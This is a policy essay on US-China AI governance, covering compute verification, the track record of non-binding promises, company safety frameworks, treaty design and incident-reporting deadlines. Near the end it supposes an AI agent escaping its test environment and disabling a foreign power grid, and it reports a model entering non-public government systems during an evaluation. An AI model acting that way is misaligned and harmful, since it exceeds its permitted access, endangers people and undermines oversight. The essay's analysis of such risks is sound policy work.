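The employees' *Pacing the Frontier* said in July that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Checking a single rack is much easier than checking a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips and an owner who wants to cheat. Harack and colleagues' estimate of a "few years" seems plausible for civilian sites, but only if governments start paying for work at data-centre scale.

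For now, most rules rely on reports that companies write about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) mentions such reporting requirements in the European Union, the United States and China, and warns that they do not replace outside checks. Company reports could support a common approach in which the United States and China each carry out the same minimum commitments at home, but not one in which they check each other.

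Researchers from both countries have at least begun to work on that together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad aims into claims that can be checked through oversight, technical proofs and monitored infrastructure. They say some of these methods are more mature than others, and they want officials and companies to help test them. It is less clear who would do the checking in China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight government, party and military bodies with a stake in the subject and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. American testers might therefore not know which body to tell about a worrying result.

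## Do non-binding promises change what states and companies do?

Some non-binding promises change behavior, but usually by less than the raw figures suggest. Chinese hacking of foreign companies fell steeply around 2015, when Xi Jinping promised to stop the theft of trade secrets, but the decline began more than a year before his promise. Most of the AI companies that promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks have done so, though the frameworks commit them to little. When American officials have tried to reach China in a crisis, they have often received no answer.

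Declarations can be useful even if governments are not especially honest. Once a text is public, other countries know what to expect, and critics at home can hold the government to its word. Officials who have promised to cooperate may set up an institute or a yearly meeting, and its staff then have their own reasons to keep it going. Lawmakers can also copy a declaration's ideas into statutes, which carry penalties.

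### Compliance and effect

A promise has an effect only if a government or company behaves differently because of it. A state that never intended to let AI launch its nuclear weapons can keep a promise not to do so without changing anything. The promise may still reassure a rival, which is a separate benefit.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains why a good record of compliance can mislead. Other scholars had found that states keep most of their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and that breaches usually come from unclear wording, lack of capacity or economic upheaval rather than cheating. They concluded that governments should respond to breaches with discussion and help rather than punishment.

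Downs and colleagues accept the finding but reject the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at 15 concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and at 15 in a district that hasn't cut them. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestra may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play. States likewise choose what to promise, and they rarely spend much time negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

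Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements are harder to sustain. In one of their examples, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs if they had no treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if a country that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but a declaration with no agreed retaliation is likely to be shallow.

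Nobody can observe what a state would have done without its promise. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it roughly, either from what the state was doing when it made the promise or from the trend in earlier years. The two methods can give very different answers.

### Promises between rivals

| Promise | Measure of conduct | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972 (binding) | Reported incidents between the two navies | A substantial fall in the first decade |
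| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Treatment of dissidents | Arrests, then an effect that historians still debate |
| US-China hotlines, 1998 and 2008 | Whether officials talk in a crisis | Half a day of silence in 2001, a refused call in 2023 |
| Obama-Xi understanding on commercial hacking, 2015 | Intrusions that a security company detected | A steep fall that had begun in 2014, then American charges of a breach |

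On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi each promised that his government would not hack into computers to steal intellectual property for economic gain, or "knowingly support" anyone who did. They did not rule out ordinary spying on each other's governments and armies. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, gives the best count of what followed. It reviewed 72 groups suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

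In June 2016 American security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its promise on economic cyber-espionage, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report. Intrusions had fallen far below their peak, but they had been falling since mid-2014, so much of the decline would probably have happened without the promise. FireEye attributes the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, publicity about Chinese hacking, and American pressure. The Justice Department had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015 the press reported that the White House was preparing sanctions. Intrusions dropped again just before the visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

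The count has other weaknesses. FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, so the number would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. FireEye also counted intrusions of every kind, although the promise covered only commercial theft, and some of the hackers' targets, such as navigation technology, had both military and commercial uses. A few groups carried on as before, and in spring 2016 three of them broke into four semiconductor-related firms, though FireEye did not see them take any data.

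Any restraint China showed did not last, at least in the American view. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, and American officials accused China of breaking the 2015 promise. China denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to lose from another quarrel. American pressure most likely did more than the promise to change China's conduct, though the promise may have prolonged the change for a while. None of the AI declarations is backed by a comparable threat.

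If the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 worked, it did so through people outside government. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and nearly every European state endorsed the non-binding text. The Soviet government wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders and accepted language on human rights in return. Within a year, dissidents in Moscow had formed a group to report on Soviet compliance, and in 1977 the founders of Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia cited the Act against their own government. The Soviet authorities arrested many members of the Moscow group, and the few who remained free dissolved the group in 1982.

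After seven years, Soviet conduct suggested that the Act had failed. Some historians think it later helped to bring down communist rule, but economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms also contributed, and the effects of the three can't be measured separately. The example also applies poorly to China today, where an independent group could hardly monitor the party's AI promises in public. Chinese scientists and officials can still quote Xi's words on human control when they argue for stricter rules. Americans can openly cite their own government's promises, but the government can ignore such appeals.

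### A rule that navies used, and a telephone nobody answered

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union made a binding and much more specific promise about incidents at sea. The Soviet navy had grown since the Cuban missile crisis, and its ships and aircraft were having more accidents and confrontations with American ones, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The two sides reached agreement after only two rounds of talks. Their main duties, according to the Federation of American Scientists, were to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, to pass information about incidents through naval attachés, and to meet every year. A year later, they also promised not to make simulated attacks on each other's civilian ships.

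Incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation (2016), though relations were improving for much of that time, which may account for part of the fall. An episode from 1983 is better evidence of the agreement's effect. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet navy interfered with American and Japanese ships during the recovery operation. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the American fleet commander recalled that the Soviets stopped. Relations were then about as bad as at any time since the missile crisis, so the Soviet navy seems unlikely to have stopped of its own accord. The agreement reached its fiftieth anniversary in 2022, although the Naval Historical Foundation (2022) expected no celebration while Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

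Legal force may not be the main reason for this success. In 1998 the United States and China signed a maritime agreement with many of the same provisions, including yearly meetings. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, they left out the system of signals that the Americans and Soviets had developed for their ships. In July 2000 a former Pentagon official called the agreement a successful confidence-building measure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2013).

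Nine months later, on a Sunday morning in April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance plane collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot was lost, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, told The Wire China (2026) that the foreign ministry took no calls from the embassy until about nine that night. By then the ministry had chosen a negotiator and prepared five accusations and demands. Prueher thought Chinese officials wanted a "pretty good game plan" before they spoke to anyone.

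American officials later said that the crisis had nearly got out of control in its first 48 hours (Los Angeles Times, *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours*, 2001). On the fifth day, the Pentagon suggested the maritime agreement as a possible basis for discussing the collision (Congressional Research Service, *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*, 2001). China held the crew for 11 days. Prueher credits a carefully worded letter and some help from his contacts close to President Jiang Zemin with ending the crisis, and does not credit any hotline.

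The American and Chinese militaries had no telephone link of their own at the time. They agreed on one in February 2008, after years of talks, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. A year later, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. The Pentagon called, but "no one answered", a former adviser told the Associated Press (*U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon*, Fortune, 2023). Officials spoke about 24 hours later. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. His ministry said the United States had not created "the proper atmosphere".

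The link is a procedure for requesting a call, and the other side has at least 48 hours to respond. China can therefore leave an American request unanswered during a crisis without breaking the agreement. David Sedney, who negotiated it for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings, but on anything sensitive they promised to call back and did not. American commanders want to talk immediately so that an accident doesn't escalate. Chinese leaders want to agree among themselves first, and they suspect that Americans use hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation. The 2026 incident channel may have less of this problem, because the country that has the accident is supposed to send the warning, which can be useful even without a reply.

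### What the summits left behind

Defenders of the AI declarations can point to several institutions. After Bletchley, scientists led by Yoshua Bengio wrote the International AI Safety Report, a review of what AI can do and what could go wrong. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the report as an "authoritative source". Officials everywhere can now start from the same summary of the evidence, although no government has to act on it.

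Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. President Biden signed a large executive order on AI two days before the summit, so the United States might have created its institute anyway. The institutes' international network, formed in 2024, seems less likely to have come about without the summits. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

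The network has survived partly by narrowing its purpose. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members dropped "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February, CAISI said it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

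The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have finished their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. Testers in Seoul and London may now at least interpret a score the same way. This work is modest, but governments would need it before they could agree on any threshold for dangerous models.

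Asia Society reports that in April the White House forced out Collin Burns, the new head of the American institute, CAISI, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. The pause cannot have been total, since CAISI and its British counterpart later published their assessment of Kimi K3. Five leading developers still voluntarily let CAISI test their models.

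CAISI has survived a change of president, a new name and the loss of its leader. The dialogue that American and Chinese officials opened in Geneva in 2024 had no such organisation behind it, and it did not continue under the new administration. Asia Society says this was mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran it without the agencies that understand frontier models.

China has created a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and the summits seem to have helped. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley helped to make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in Beijing. Well-connected experts, many at Tsinghua University, then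 built a body that could talk to the new foreign institutes, and launched it alongside the Paris summit in February 2025.

CnAISDA is probably the best example of an AI summit changing something inside China, but the change is limited. It is a coalition of existing organisations that mainly represents China abroad. When Singer and colleagues studied it, it did not test models itself, though several of its members did. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it largely because China wanted a part in international discussions. China has not got the part it wanted, because the institutes' network left it out at the start, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted, and it is still not a member. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also found obstacles to CnAISDA's influence within China.

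### Did AI companies keep their promises?

Companies build the models, so governments have also collected promises from them. In 2023 leading AI developers began making eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They answered each question for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

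The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company could have scored zero because it had done nothing or because it had not disclosed its defences, which might be a sensible precaution. Some of the companies also barely develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect.

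The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with safety, had the six highest scores. This could mean that membership helps, or that the companies most interested in safety were more willing to join and would have done most of these things anyway. Wang and colleagues do not try to determine how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. They recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making a promise, partly to show what they did because of it.

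The Seoul commitments of 2024 were more demanding. Twenty companies signed them, including the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that level. Twelve published a framework, and all three Chinese companies were among the eight that did not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six that failed to publish. IBM and Samsung also signed, but it lists them neither among the companies that published nor among those that did not, which would explain the difference.

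The timing of the companies' frameworks suggests that the Seoul promise had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the promise was made. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, days before the deadline, which was the Paris summit. Without the promise, they might still have published something eventually, but probably not all in the same week.

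The frameworks' contents are less impressive. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better by adopting practices already in use. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. For loss of control, the frameworks mostly described research still to be done rather than precautions.

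These grades measure written policies against an ambitious standard, but they don't show whether companies followed those policies. A company that took strong precautions but didn't describe them would score badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI graded.

The grades do show how hard it would be to catch a company breaking its commitments. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and several companies measure their risks against what competitors do, so all of them could lower their standards together. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that an auditor has to interpret a vague commitment before grading it. A company could first turn each commitment into specific controls, which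 are easier for staff to follow.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides the clearest example of a broken promise. According to Stelling and colleagues, it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its tests, although its framework committed it to sharing the results of its evaluations. Its draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for cyber abilities, and the final version of the framework, from August 2025, no longer contained them.

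### Can a shallow promise deepen?

The usual reply to Downs and colleagues is that a shallow agreement can be a first step. Governments get used to meeting, learn what they can measure, and find it easier to ask for more. Company frameworks have followed this path to some extent. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show compliance through a code of practice that requires a framework. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The code and the California law both came less than a year and a half after companies voluntarily promised frameworks in Seoul.

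It is still unclear what would count as a violation in California. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework also has a reason to write a vague one, unless the law specifies what the framework must contain. Europe's code does set such criteria.

Climate diplomacy is a less encouraging precedent. The 1992 climate convention only encouraged countries to stabilise their emissions. Five years later, in the Kyoto Protocol, governments set numerical limits for developed countries and began to negotiate over how to enforce them. But these stricter commitments bound neither of the two countries that now matter most for AI, because the United States never ratified the protocol and China, as a developing country, had no limit to meet.

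The promises made under the Helsinki Final Act became stricter over time, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union left. In 1975 the states that endorsed it promised three weeks' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, with no inspections. In Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to six weeks and agreed to accept inspections at short notice, with no right to refuse. The Stockholm text was also not a treaty. This progress took 11 years and a new Soviet leader, and the stricter promises came with a way to check them, much as Downs and colleagues would expect.

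## How much national difference can a common approach allow?

A common approach can let each government choose its own laws, agencies and penalties, provided that the two agree on the few details for which each relies on the other. If an American model escapes into Chinese networks, the Chinese government has good reason to care whether the US government thinks the event is worth a call, and how soon, but little reason to care which American law made the developer report it. Diplomats can allow national differences in how states carry out a commitment, which subjects it covers, and which states join.

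### What Bletchley left to each country

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* is still the strongest statement about AI risk that both powers have endorsed, and it refers twice to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". In one passage, the governments accept that countries may classify risks according to those circumstances. In the other, they plan to build "respective risk-based policies" while recognising that their approaches may differ. Each government can therefore decide which AI risks are serious and what to do about them. One country could register every public chatbot and treat political opinions in its answers as a danger, another could rely on companies' own tests, and both would comply with the declaration.

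The declaration's wording does limit how much national policies can differ. The policies are meant "to ensure safety in light of such risks", and the governments intended to identify those risks together. A government with no policy on frontier models would depart from the declaration, but almost any policy would satisfy it.

There seems to be no public record of the negotiations, so it is unclear who asked for the phrase or whether anyone insisted on it, but something like it was probably necessary. In November 2023 the European Union was finishing a binding AI law, Britain had decided not to legislate yet, President Biden had just signed an executive order, and China had been regulating public chatbots since August. None of them would have endorsed a text that implied that its own approach was wrong.

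The United States and China had also used this kind of phrase in November 2014, when Presidents Obama and Xi added "in light of different national circumstances" to the UN principle that countries share responsibility for the climate, but not equally. China kept the principle, and the United States could argue that China's duties should grow as it became richer. Negotiators put almost the same words into the Paris Agreement a year later.

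Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 REAIM text, even though it is full of flexible phrases like "where appropriate". Such wording addresses the objection that foreigners are writing a country's laws, but a government also has to want the agreement.

### One aim, different national measures

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who warned that states readily keep promises that demand little, also argued that groups that start small tend to achieve deeper cooperation. Many people similarly assume that an agreement open to reluctant states must require less of every member. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's conclusion to an assumption that all members must adopt the same policy.

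Suppose that eleven states, ranked from cleanest to dirtiest, vote on a single pollution limit. The middle state, the sixth, gets its preferred limit. If only the five cleanest states join, the third gets its preferred limit, which is stricter. Admitting dirtier states therefore weakens the limit. Oddly, the two cleanest members of the small group could pollute more than they did before joining and still comply. Gilligan points out that real agreements seldom work like this, and shows that the trade-off between wider membership and stricter limits disappears in a large class of problems if members can bargain over different limits for each state.

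An example using the same kind of scoring as Gilligan shows why. Three states would prefer to emit 6, 6 and 9 units of pollution (or, for AI, units of risk to their neighbours). Each state's loss is the square of the distance between its own emissions and its preferred level, plus the square of every other state's emissions. If the members of an agreement minimise their combined losses, each emits its preferred level divided by the number of members. An agreement between the first two states therefore reduces their emissions from 6 to 3 each. If the third, more reluctant state joins, the limits become 2, 2 and 3. The third state still emits 50% more than each of the others, but they cut more than they did without it because their cuts now benefit one more member.

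The example also shows the weakness, which is that the third state would rather stay out while the other two cooperate. Its loss is then only 18, compared with 44 if all three cooperate and 72 without any agreement. The others could make their cuts conditional on its joining, leaving it to choose between losses of 44 and 72. Gilligan therefore treats the number of ratifications needed for a treaty to take effect as an important choice.

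For AI, this suggests that a country willing to test its models for 30 days should not be limited to ten because another country refuses to test for longer. An agreement could record both commitments. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) adds that depth has several dimensions, including how specific the obligations are. Negotiators could therefore be strict about what a test must examine and lenient about how long it takes.

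The Paris Agreement lets countries choose their own climate targets within a common process. Every member must submit a climate plan every five years, and each new plan is supposed to go further than the last. Experts review what countries report. A country breaks the treaty if it submits no plan, but not if it misses its target.

Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries kept all their pledges, compared with 3 to 3.5°C in projections from the time of the agreement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries probably account for much of the improvement. The pledges still fall short of the treaty's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Only 13 of 195 members submitted their latest plans by the February 2025 deadline, and the United States left for the second time in January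 2026.

National pledges would suit some AI commitments better than others. Cuts in emissions add up, so even a weak climate pledge helps a little, and the same is true of money for AI safety research. But if ten laboratories protect their models from thieves and an eleventh doesn't, the thieves will go to the eleventh. Voluntary targets work poorly against a danger that depends on the weakest safeguards.

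Governments can also recognise another state's rules as equivalent to their own. American and European medicines regulators rely on each other's factory inspections, so they don't both have to inspect the same plant. The American regulator first had to assess each EU country's inspectorate, which it finished doing in 2019. Recognition has gone less well with personal data. The European Commission twice accepted American privacy protections as adequate, and the EU's highest court annulled both decisions, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. A third arrangement began in 2023.

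If allies have this much trouble once intelligence agencies are involved, the United States and China won't accept each other's general verdict that a model is safe. They might accept a result on one narrow question, such as whether a model helps users make a nerve agent, if they had agreed beforehand on how to test for it.

### A few subjects first

A narrow agreement can leave out many national differences. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known success. It initially covered eight chemicals. Governments agreed to freeze and then halve their use of the main group, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), but they did not all have to reach the same level, and developing countries had ten more years. Gilligan notes that only 29 states and the European Community had joined when the treaty came into force in 1989, but that they accounted for 82% of the world's CFC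 consumption.

The members then added duties, agreeing in 1990 to phase CFCs out altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. China joined in 1991. The treaty now covers nearly a hundred substances and every UN member state. Production of almost all the original chemicals has ended, and the ozone layer is recovering. The treaty also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell.

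As with the ozone problem, very few companies make the dangerous product, but the differences are less encouraging. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but no company sells a harmless substitute for a frontier model. Members of the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. The United States already restricts chip sales to China but has not offered to relax those restrictions in return for safety commitments. Scientists found the illegal CFCs by sampling the air, a method that would not detect a secretly trained model.

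The American and Chinese governments have begun with a narrow agenda. Their September talks in New York covered shared information and early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Bessent left open the possibility of covering more later. In his November speech, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced.

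Research on trade offers some support for starting this way. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that a large, varied membership discourages deep cooperation in a first agreement, but they expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. However, trade officials can offer each other something in every round, which may be harder for officials discussing AI accidents.

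The follow-up may never happen. A dialogue that begins with accident warnings could still be limited to them in ten years, with the speed of frontier research off the agenda. The Montreal negotiators guarded against this by requiring members to reassess the controls at least every four years in light of new science. The only date the United States and China set in September was for their next exchange.

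### Going ahead without Washington or Beijing

When a power won't join on acceptable terms, the others can proceed without it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, tried this with a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it opened for signature in September 2024 to countries well beyond Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain, but not China.

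The treaty leaves its members wide discretion. It does not apply to national defence, as SecurityWeek noted, so a member's army could use a frontier model without any duty under it. Members also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still respect international law. Most research and development is exempt too.

Members can also choose how to apply the treaty to private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. The Council of Europe's text requires each member to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private activity, a member need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It may do so either by applying the treaty's obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures" (European Commission, 2025). The EU and Norway declared that they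 would apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. If the United States ratified the treaty, it could also choose other measures and might argue that voluntary testing qualified.

Critics object that allowing this much national difference leaves too little of a common approach. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that unclear duties for companies could undermine the treaty's main aim of making AI activities consistent with human rights. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly acknowledged that drafters had to accommodate diverse legal traditions but found the resulting provisions general and abstract, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The Assembly urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private companies.

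Flexibility has not brought quick ratification either. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, as the Council explained when Canada and Japan signed. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but nobody else had done so by October. The United States signed under the Biden administration, but its signature does not bind it to the treaty's obligations, and ratification under President Trump is unlikely.

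China has led its own group, WAICO, without the United States. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, before China formed partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. This timing weakens the claim by Chinese state media and commentators, reported by Asia Times (2026), that Washington sought AI talks because it feared losing ground after those partnerships. If the claim were true, it would be a strong argument for going ahead alone.

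Middle powers, which have influence but no frontier industry comparable to America's or China's, have their own reasons to act together. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres. Middle powers can't control how American and Chinese laboratories train models, but they can set conditions for selling those models. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but it must still obey the underlying law to offer its models in Europe. Some middle powers also control parts of the chip supply chain, although using that control against the United States would be risky for countries that depend on American protection.

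The mine-ban treaty of 1997 shows how far such a group can get without the great powers. Campaigners and smaller states negotiated it after talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to produce a ban. States now discuss autonomous weapons in that same forum. More than 160 states eventually joined the treaty, many destroyed their stockpiles, and the trade in mines nearly disappeared, but the United States, China and Russia stayed out. A ban that leaves out the strongest armies is hardest to keep for the countries that fear those armies most, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

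Whether a wide treaty is worth the effort depends partly on how much its members differ. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argue that a single agreement wastes incentives because it offers the same terms to states that find compliance easy and states that find it hard. Separate bilateral deals fit each state better, but states have to negotiate every one. Because the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, one bilateral deal would cover most of the problem. MacCarthy and Schonander say that how to extend their dialogue to other countries is still an open question.

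### The American, Chinese and European systems

Any minimum commitment would have to fit the systems governments already have. As of late 2026, those systems differ in what they examine and when they examine it.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Voluntary federal access, up to 30 days ahead | Security assessment and registration of many public services | Developers must assess and reduce risks |
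| Main concern | Cyberattacks, weapons and national security | Content, public opinion and data security | "Systemic" risks, including loss of control |
| Models used only inside a company | California requires large developers to assess the risks | Outside the registration rules | Mostly outside until the developer markets the model |
| Who can act against a breach | State authorities, and Commerce through export controls | The Cyberspace Administration | The European Commission, since August 2026 |

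The American system appears voluntary but is partly compulsory. In his executive order of June 2026, Trump said he was not imposing a licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's analysis of the order describes the result as a licensing system in practice. California law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York law will do so from January 2027.

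China requires public AI services that could influence opinion to register and undergo security checks before launch. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a marker in the file's metadata. Labels help people recognise a fake video, but they would not stop an AI agent that had escaped from a laboratory.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's developer must test it, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

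These systems could not easily produce a common approval for a frontier model, because China also checks for political content. They are more alike in how they respond when something goes wrong, because all three jurisdictions have rules that require someone to report it to the authorities.

### A duty to report serious AI incidents

| Rule | Deadline | Who reports, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Large developers, to the state |
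| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Developers, mainly to the state's emergency office |
| The EU's code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Developers that follow the code, to the EU's AI Office |
| China's cyber-incident measures | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other networks | The network's operator, to regulators or the police |

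Under the European code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The law behind the code requires only that developers report "without undue delay". China's measures, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines but are not specific to AI. They apply to incidents above a certain size, such as a leak of a million people's personal data.

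Suppose that at nine on a Monday morning, American engineers discover that their agent has left a test environment and shut down part of a Chinese power grid, injuring several people. If the Chinese grid operator noticed the failure at the same time, it would have to report it by ten. The American developer would have until Thursday morning under New York's rule and more than two weeks under California's, unless people were still in danger. For several days, the Chinese government could know that its grid had failed while nobody in the US government was entitled to know why, and a mistaken accusation would be most likely during that time.

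If the two governments agreed on the same deadline for warning each other of incidents, the clock would have to start when the developer or operator discovers the incident. Each government could then set whatever domestic deadline let it warn the other in time. If each instead had 24 hours from when it learned of an incident, a Chinese warning could arrive about 28 hours after an ordinary network operator found the problem. An American warning might take four days if the incident was reported to New York, or 16 if it was reported to California, even if the state passed the report on at once.

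The different thresholds for reporting are an even bigger problem. California counts the theft of a model as a critical safety incident, which a company must report, only if the theft results in death or injury. The European code gives a developer five days to report stolen model weights, whether or not anyone has misused them. In China, an operator's duty to report depends on damage to networks, data or the services that rely on them, so a laboratory that caught a model copying itself before it did any harm might not have to report it.

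A real case from June 2026 falls into the same gap. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, the channel would be useful only if both governments thought an intrusion with no known victims deserved a warning.

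For the incident channel to work, both governments need the same threshold for reporting incidents. They could start with a model entering computers in the other country without permission and the theft of a model above an agreed level of ability. They also need the same reporting deadline, counted from discovery, and a contact point on each side, staffed at all hours by people who can understand the message. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a lack of such understanding at the 2024 Geneva talks, where the American team consisted of technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

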